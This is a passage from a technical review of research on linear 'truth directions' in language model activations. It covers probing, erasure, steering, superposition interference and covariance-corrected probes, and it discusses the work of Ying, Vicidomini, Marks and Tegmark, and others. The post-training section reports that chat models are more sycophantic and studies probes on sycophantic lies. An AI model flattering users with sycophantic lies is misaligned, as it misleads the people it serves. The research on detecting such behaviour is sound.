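Ying and colleagues looked for directions of different generality by training a probe on all domains, removing its direction from the activations and training another on what remained. The first five directions all had high accuracy across the domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on lies about insider trading. After they also removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, most of the directions they could still find worked well in one domain and were close to chance in the others.

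A model may have fewer than five general truth features even if five probes at right angles to one another are all accurate. Suppose truth adds the single vector $(1, 1)$ to the activations, and the second coordinate is much noisier than the first. The best probe relies mainly on the first coordinate. Removing that probe's direction leaves a difference between true and false statements in the second coordinate, so a new probe at right angles to the first can also separate them. Removing a probe's direction erases a feature completely only if the probe points along the vector that the feature adds. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure is not ideal for erasing a concept and say they used it because it yields several accurate directions.

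Their second experiment avoids this problem with LEACE, a method that removes all linearly readable information about a chosen label. They erased one kind of truth at a time and retrained the probes. Probes for the other kinds remained accurate in their own domains, but each now transferred to some domains and failed in others. Where a probe transferred depended on both the erased domain and the domain it was trained on.

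Erasing a direction damaged some domains but not others, which is evidence that domains partly share their truth directions. Erasing a single general direction would have damaged every domain, while if each domain had only its own direction, erasing one would not have affected the others and there would have been little transfer even before erasure. In a simple model fitted to the results, most of the shared information came from directions common to three to six domains. That estimate assumes that a probe's performance is the sum of contributions from separate subspaces, but the evidence for partial sharing does not depend on this assumption.

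### Steering towards correct answers

A direction that can be used to read whether a statement is true from a model's activations may not be useful for steering the model. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with about 1,000 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as two people's names. They added a truth direction to the MLP output at layer 15 and measured how this changed the log probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one.

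Domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, which raises the odds of the correct answer by about 5 per cent. The general direction changed it by −0.07, which lowers the odds by about 7 per cent, because it made both answers more probable but increased the wrong one's probability by a larger factor. The effects were larger on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, at about 0.10 for the domain-specific directions and −0.11 for the general one.

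Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be only a mixture of specific ones, which a probe can read but the model does not use. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the general direction had to cover sycophancy as well as facts, while the test contained only factual questions. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The effects are small, and none of the directions reliably changed the model's answer.

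The result seems to conflict with that of Marks and Tegmark, whose direction from statements about cities had a large effect on whether the model labelled Spanish translations as true or false. But Ying and colleagues measured how well the model recalled an answer, and a model could use a shared truth direction to judge statements without using it to retrieve facts. The methods for finding the directions also differed. Ying and colleagues used logistic regression, which gave the direction with the weaker effect in Marks and Tegmark's 13-billion-parameter model.

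### The effect of post-training

Sycophantic lies are less separate from other falsehoods before post-training, the stage that turns a language model into an assistant. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth and applied them to sycophantic lies. The AUC was 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, and 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. These probes penalized large weights more strongly than those in the main experiment, which may be why the value for the large chat model is above 0.55.

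The researchers suggest that post-training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. Their comparison shows that the two changes occur together, but doesn't establish that one causes the other. In the Qwen models they tested, the difference appeared only with the stronger penalty. Post-training also does not always separate truth directions. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus models described earlier, fine-tuning corrected the inverted readings on negated statements, which brought affirmative and negated statements closer together.

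### What each side can still claim

Supporters of a general truth direction can point to transfer between statements with almost nothing in common, such as numerical comparisons and Spanish translations. They can also explain the failure on negation, since the general direction is weak in early layers and becomes dominant later. Their claim is strongest for facts the model can recall in a step or two, when the direction is read in the middle layers or later. It does not extend to every kind of lie. Levinstein and Herrmann's objection also still applies, because a direction for "commonly believed" would produce much the same results on uncontroversial statements.

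Selective erasure and the probes that fail on sycophantic lies are good evidence for several truth directions. Low cosine similarity no longer adds much, and neither does a gap between a simple direction and a better probe. On a mixture of two datasets, Vicidomini found that the main direction of difference between true and false statements had an AUC of 0.64, while logistic regression reached 0.84. Vicidomini attributes the gap to a truth direction that varies with the material, but logistic regression also uses a single direction, so the gap shows that a better single direction was available.

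The two positions are compatible if a model represents both a general property and more specific ones that correlate with it. A probe trained on one domain then picks up a mixture of these properties, and how well it works in another domain depends on which of them still match the labels there. The probe can also fail in a new domain because other active features interfere with its reading, even when the truth direction has not changed.

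## How much does superposition interfere with reading truth along one direction?

Other features can disturb a truth probe in two ways. Features unrelated to truth add noise to each reading. Features that are more common in true statements than in false ones also change the direction researchers estimate, and collecting more statements of the same kind does not correct this error.

### Noise from unrelated features

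Suppose truth adds 1 to the reading, and 20 other features of the same size are active, with random directions. By the earlier estimate, their interference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k/d}$. AUC depends on the difference between a true and a false statement's readings, which averages 1 and has a standard deviation $\sqrt2$ times as large as that of a single reading. By the normal approximation,

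$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{2k}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. In 512 dimensions the AUC is 0.9998, and in a 64-dimensional subspace, such as the one an attention head copies through, it is 0.90. So this noise hardly affects a probe on the full stream, provided that truth is as strong as the other features. If it is only a fifth as strong, the AUC in 512 dimensions falls to 0.76.

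Unrelated features also add noise to the estimated direction. In any finite sample, some of them will by chance be more common among the true statements. These imbalances shrink as the sample grows.

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) measured this error in synthetic data. They built activation vectors from dictionaries with up to 100 times as many features as dimensions, chose one feature as the target and drew 400 pairs of examples with high and low values of it. They estimated the target's direction as the difference between the means of the high and low classes, then compared this estimate with the true direction. They measured signal to noise as the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two classes. Across 6,000 runs, the accuracy of the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.91 with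 this ratio, but only −0.33 with the number of active features and −0.01 with the largest overlap between features.

Much of this follows from arithmetic. If the other features are independent of the class and each class has $n$ examples, the cosine similarity between the estimated and the true direction is approximately

$$\cos \approx \sqrt{1-\frac{1}{n\cdot\text{SNR}}},$$

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. Overlaps do not appear in the formula, and the number of active features matters only through the variance. The experiment also varied the squared gap between the classes 81-fold but the number of active features only sixfold. The weak correlation with the number of active features therefore does not show that sparsity is unimportant.

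In real models, the ratio correlated with how strongly a model responded to steering along the mean difference. The correlation was 0.76 across six chat models and 38 datasets. For the five truthfulness datasets, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.86 across models. But the synthetic experiment does not cover the more serious error, because every background feature in its data was independent of the class.

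### Tilt from correlated features

Let $\delta_j$ be the average value of feature $j$ in true statements minus its average in false ones. If truth itself differs by 1 between the classes, the difference between the class means is

$$\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}} = a_{\text{truth}} + \sum_j \delta_j\, a_j .$$

For example, if the true statements in a training set are about famous places more often than the false ones, the estimated direction includes some of the direction for fame. A larger sample makes the estimate of $\delta_j$ more precise but does not remove the fame component. The probe then makes systematic errors on new data where fame and truth are unrelated, or where the false statements are the ones about famous places.

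This tilt can occur without superposition. Even if the fame and truth directions were at right angles, the mean difference would still contain $\delta_j$ times the fame direction. So a probe's failure on new data is not, by itself, evidence that features overlap.

Overlap makes the problem worse. Suppose truth and fame have the directions used earlier for "cat" and "happy", $a_{\text{truth}} = (1, 0)$ and $a_{\text{fame}} = (0.6, 0.8)$, which overlap by 0.6. Reading along the truth direction then picks up 0.6 of the fame feature, even if the estimate of $a_{\text{truth}}$ is perfect. As before, the probe direction $(1, -0.75)$ removes this interference, but its length is 1.25, so it raises the background noise from all other features by 25 per cent.

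If the two features are also correlated in the training data, the errors add up. Suppose 75 per cent of the true statements and 25 per cent of the false ones are about famous places. The mean difference is then $(1.3, 0.4)$. Along this direction, truth changes the reading by 1.3 and fame changes it by 1.1, or 85 per cent as much.

### The covariance-corrected probe

A better probe takes into account how the activation vectors vary among statements with the same label. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix within the classes. The covariance-corrected probe is

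$$b = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}).$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions along which statements of the same class vary widely. The resulting direction, the Fisher discriminant, maximises the variance of the readings between classes relative to the variance within them. Marks and Tegmark proved that logistic regression finds the same direction if it has unlimited data and both classes have the same covariance.

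The correction balances interference against background noise. In the two-feature example, suppose half of the true statements and half of the false ones are about famous places, and the background noise is equal in all directions. The noise levels below are those that 20 active features produce in 512 and 64 dimensions.

| Probe direction | AUC with noise 0.20 | AUC with noise 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
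| Along truth, $(1, 0)$ | 0.980 | 0.87 |
| Removing fame, $(1, -0.75)$ | 0.998 | 0.84 |
| Covariance-corrected | 0.998, with $(1, -0.60)$ | 0.88, with $(1, -0.25)$ |

Removing most of the interference helps when there is little noise, but removing all of it does more harm than good when there is more noise. In that case, the corrected probe removes only about a third.

The correction helps less when the training data link fame and truth. With the 75 and 25 per cent split and a noise level of 0.20, it reduces the weight of fame from 85 to 26 per cent of the weight of truth. Some weight remains because fame is evidence of truth in these data. If all the true statements and none of the false ones were about famous places, fame would not vary within either class, and the correction could not distinguish the two features. Levinstein and Herrmann's objection about "true and commonly believed" is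 a case of this kind.

Better data can remove some of the tilt. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that with paired examples, the difference between the means cancels whatever the two members of a pair share. If each place appears once in a true statement and once in a false one, the place's fame cancels out. Researchers can also add statements in which an unwanted feature has the opposite relation to truth. When Marks and Tegmark added "smaller than" statements to their "larger than" training set, the probes became more accurate on other kinds of statement. But in their 13-billion-parameter model, the effect of steering with the mean difference on false statements fell from 0.71 to 0.26, which they could not explain.

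When features outnumber dimensions, no linear probe can remove all interference from other features. The probe $b$ would have to be at right angles to the representation directions of all those features. If the directions span the whole space, only the zero vector satisfies this, and it cannot read truth. A probe can remove interference from at most $d-1$ independent directions, and it is usually best to remove those that vary most in the texts at hand. The same probe may work poorly on texts where other features vary.

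A non-linear decoder can do better by estimating the strongest features, subtracting them and reading the remainder. Vompa points out that transformers can in principle do this. A model might therefore use information about truth that can't be read well along any single direction.

### Different directions for probing and steering

The covariance matrix of a large model has thousands of rows, and researchers usually have fewer labelled statements than that, so the matrix has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, solve this by adding a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

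$$b_\lambda \propto (\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}).$$

A small $\lambda$ applies most of the correction. As $\lambda$ grows, $b_\lambda$ turns towards the plain mean difference. The tests covered 13 values of $\lambda$ and the mean difference in three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using true and false answers from TruthfulQA and positive and negative reviews.

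For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had $\lambda$ close to the average variance per dimension. Their AUC on new examples was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But the new examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, so the correction may partly rely on cues specific to those datasets.

Steering worked better with directions closer to the mean difference. For a fair comparison, Sadeghi and Becker scaled each direction so that it changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. With this scaling, the best probe for truthfulness shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21 to 64 per cent as much as the mean difference did. In a sweep over ten layers, directions closer to the mean difference steered better in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

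The two-feature example shows why. The probe $(1, -0.75)$ reads truth accurately because it subtracts fame. But as a vector to add to the stream, it equals

$$1.56\,a_{\text{truth}} - 0.94\,a_{\text{fame}},$$

so it makes the statement look both truer and much less famous. More generally, multiplying the covariance-corrected probe by the overall covariance matrix of the activations gives back a multiple of the mean difference. The mean difference thus plays the part of the representation direction, but if the training data are tilted, it also includes the correlated features.

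The contrast was weaker for sentiment. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two was 27 to 56 per cent more effective. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched, so it probably came largely from the mismatch.

### One axis against a full probe

Vicidomini measured how much a simple truth direction misses in small language models. The data consist of pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." For each pair, Vicidomini subtracted one activation vector from the other and then took the direction along which these differences were largest overall. The comparison was with a logistic regression probe trained on the original activation vectors. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUCs on new pairs were:

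| Dataset | Pairs | One axis | Full probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 |

Vicidomini read every vector at the full stop, which is the same token in both sentences of a pair, so anything that separates the two vectors must have come from earlier tokens. Without the full stop, the last token is the answer, and the difference between the vectors includes the difference between the two words. In six models, removing the full stop reduced the average gap between the axis and the full probe from 0.094 to 0.016, and the two classes were already slightly separable in the embeddings, with an AUC of 0.534. The gap shrank because the axis had picked up the identity of the answer, an example of tilt, and not because truth had become one-dimensional.

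The signal at the full stop comes mainly from attention. In each of 14 models, Vicidomini examined the layer where truth was easiest to read and fitted separate axes to the outputs of attention and the MLP. Attention had the higher AUC in all 14, for example 0.845 against 0.734 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. We would expect this if attention has to bring the subject and the answer together, as in the one-layer model.

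The MLPs in later layers then made truth harder to read. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUC fell from 0.793 to 0.712 over the next three layers, but rose instead to 0.815 when the MLPs in those layers were switched off. Switching off the MLPs raised the AUC in all nine models tested, by 0.05 to 0.21 according to the table of results, while switching off attention usually lowered it.

Only a small part of this decline comes from MLPs writing directly against the truth direction. When Vicidomini removed only the part of the MLP output along the axis, the AUC rose in 17 of 18 tests, but by an average of just 0.014. Removing a random direction had no effect. The truth direction also moves from layer to layer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUC of 0.815 required a newly fitted axis, and the axis fitted to the unmodified model reached only 0.757. Removing the part of the MLP output at right angles to the axis lowered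 the AUC by 0.02 to 0.03 in three models, so some of that output is also useful to later layers.

### Is the overlap a sign of superposition?

On facts the model has not learned, the readings of true and false statements overlap heavily. Vicidomini calls this overlap the "signature of unresolved superposition". On this account, a learned fact has a clean direction of its own, while the signal for a fact the model has not learned is spread over many shared features, so a single axis cannot capture it. The gap between the axis and the full probe is supposed to measure how much of the signal the axis misses.

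But the full probe is also a single direction, so the gap cannot measure what no single direction can capture. We expect a gap whenever the full probe corrects for correlated features and the axis does not.

Random interference alone is also too weak to explain the overlap. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 dimensions, so 20 active features as strong as truth would leave the AUC indistinguishable from 1. Lowering it to 0.792 would take either about 1,160 such features or, with only 20, a truth signal an eighth as strong as the others, and that weakness would itself need an explanation.

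**Missing knowledge** is the simplest reason. Vicidomini gave the model 200 CounterFact prompts, and it completed 64 of them correctly, or 32 per cent. Suppose a model separates true from false perfectly for a share $q$ of the facts. For the others it has no information, and their readings lie between those of the known true and known false statements. A random true statement and a random false one are then in the right order unless both concern unknown facts, in which case the order is a coin toss:

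$$\text{AUC} = 1-\tfrac12(1-q)^2 .$$

For $q = 0.32$ and no interference, this is 0.77, close to the axis's 0.792. Reaching the full probe's 0.854 would require $q = 0.46$. That is possible, since a model may recognise a fact that it doesn't produce within the eight-token limit.

The formula fits some of the other models less well. OLMo-2-1B completed 33 per cent of the prompts, for which the formula predicts an AUC of 0.78, but its full probe reached only 0.644. Missing knowledge is therefore probably a large part of the explanation, but not all of it. Later in the same paper, Vicidomini comes close to this view, writing that a model has no truth direction for facts it does not know. That contradicts the idea that a truth signal for those facts exists but is spread over many features.

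The evidence that the gap itself depends on a model's knowledge is weak. Vicidomini reports that within each model family, the gap shrinks as models complete more facts, but the published figures do not consistently show this. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2b completed slightly fewer facts than the base version but had a smaller gap (0.007 versus 0.098). In the Granite family, the model that completed more facts had a slightly larger gap.

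In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the full probe's advantage in AUC grows from 0.051 on well-known facts to 0.062 on CounterFact, but AUC has less room to rise when it is already near 1. Sadeghi and Becker convert AUC to the distance between the class averages in standard deviations, $\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})$. On this scale, the advantage falls from about 1.1 on well-known facts to 0.3 on CounterFact, the opposite of what Vicidomini's account predicts.

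**Several real truth features** could explain the much larger gap on the mixed dataset. If truth about languages and truth about common misconceptions have partly different directions, a single axis has to fit both. Vicidomini favours this explanation, and fitted separate axes for 33 relations, such as a person's mother tongue or a product's manufacturer, to test how they are arranged. The pattern of similarities between the axes was much the same in all 14 models, with an average correlation of 0.80 between pairs of models after correction for measurement error.

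Overlaps caused only by randomly packing features into too few dimensions should not recur in separately trained models, so the shared pattern is evidence against accidental interference. It does not prove that each relation has its own truth feature, because all the models were tested on the same sentences. A property such as fame that correlates with truth in one relation but not in another could tilt the axes the same way in every model. Simple differences in wording are an unlikely cause, since the patterns were almost unrelated in an early layer.

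Vicidomini's method for finding the axis may also exaggerate the gap, because it gives more weight to pairs with large differences, so one group can dominate the result. In an earlier version of the experiment with eight relations, the combined axis had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the axis for continents alone, even though the truth direction for continents was opposed to those for languages. A low AUC for this axis therefore does not rule out a shared direction.

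**Too little data** makes both directions uncertain. With 250 pairs and five-fold cross-validation, each direction comes from 200 pairs in 1,536 dimensions, and the well-known facts provide only 36 pairs for each fit. Vicidomini estimates the sampling error of an AUC at about 0.022 for 250 pairs, which is twice the difference between the gaps of 0.051 and 0.062. The gap of 0.203 on the mixture is far too large to be sampling error in the test, although a small training set may still have made the axis worse.

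Comparing models of different widths does not support the superposition account either. If lack of room caused the gap, the gap should shrink in wider models. It was 0.057 in the narrowest of the 14 models, which has 896 dimensions, and 0.118 in the widest, which has 3,072. Among the six models with 2,048 dimensions, it ranged from 0.028 to 0.141. This is only a rough test because the models also differ in training data and probably in how many features they represent.

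A real overlap between truth and another feature is not necessarily caused by a shortage of dimensions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that a network can arrange correlated features so that their interference reinforces the signal. If claims about famous places are usually true in the training text, giving fame and truth similar directions could help the model. The same overlap would cause a probe to make errors on a test set where famous and obscure places are equally likely to appear in false statements.

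### Changing the overlap directly

To test whether superposition causes the errors, researchers would have to change how much features overlap while keeping the model's knowledge and the test data the same. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, developed a method that could do this. They further trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, adding a penalty on overlaps between representation directions. They then fixed these directions, routed the layer's activations through the autoencoder and fine-tuned the language model around it.

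The penalty reduced the overlaps without lowering the model's score on mathematical word problems. To test whether this made edits more precise, Miller and colleagues replaced the feature for one first name with the feature for another while the model solved a problem. In 3,960 tests, the new name appeared in the answer 74.9 per cent of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2 per cent without one. The solutions remained about as accurate in both cases.

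The evidence that other features were less disturbed is more mixed. With the strongest penalty, the edited text and the set of active features both stayed slightly closer to the original than without a penalty. With the two weaker penalties, both measures were worse than without one. The directions cannot all be orthogonal, because the dictionary has more features than Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions. Miller and colleagues prove an upper limit on an edit's side effects. This limit depends on the sum of a feature's squared overlaps with all the others. For this dictionary, that sum must average at least 27 however the directions are arranged, so the limit guarantees little isolation.

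The experiments concerned names, places and animals, but the same method could test truth. Researchers could add a truth direction to the dictionary, vary the penalty on its overlaps and fine-tune a copy of the model for each setting. They would have to confirm that every copy still completes the same facts, because fine-tuning can change what a model knows. They should also measure the overlap between the truth probe and the other features' representation directions, since that product determines the interference. The possible causes then make different predictions:

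| Cause of a low AUC | Change that should raise it |
|---|---|
| Superposition | Reducing the overlaps with truth, with the same facts and the same statements |
| Missing knowledge | Testing only facts that the model completes correctly |
| Several truth features | Fitting a separate direction for each relation |
| Too little data | Fitting the same direction on more statements |

Several causes may act together, so the experiment should vary these conditions separately and in combination. It should also report the AUC of both the mean difference and the covariance-corrected probe. If reducing the overlaps raises only the mean difference's AUC, the covariance correction could already remove that interference.

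This test would take fewer resources on the four-token task. The task has only one relation, the data are unlimited, and researchers can check that the model has memorised every fact, which rules out the other three causes. The main runs already had more tokens than dimensions. Researchers could add unrelated features to the sequences, a few at a time, and repeat the training at several widths. If interference limits how accurately truth can be read, the AUC should fall as more of these features are active together and rise again as the model gets wider.
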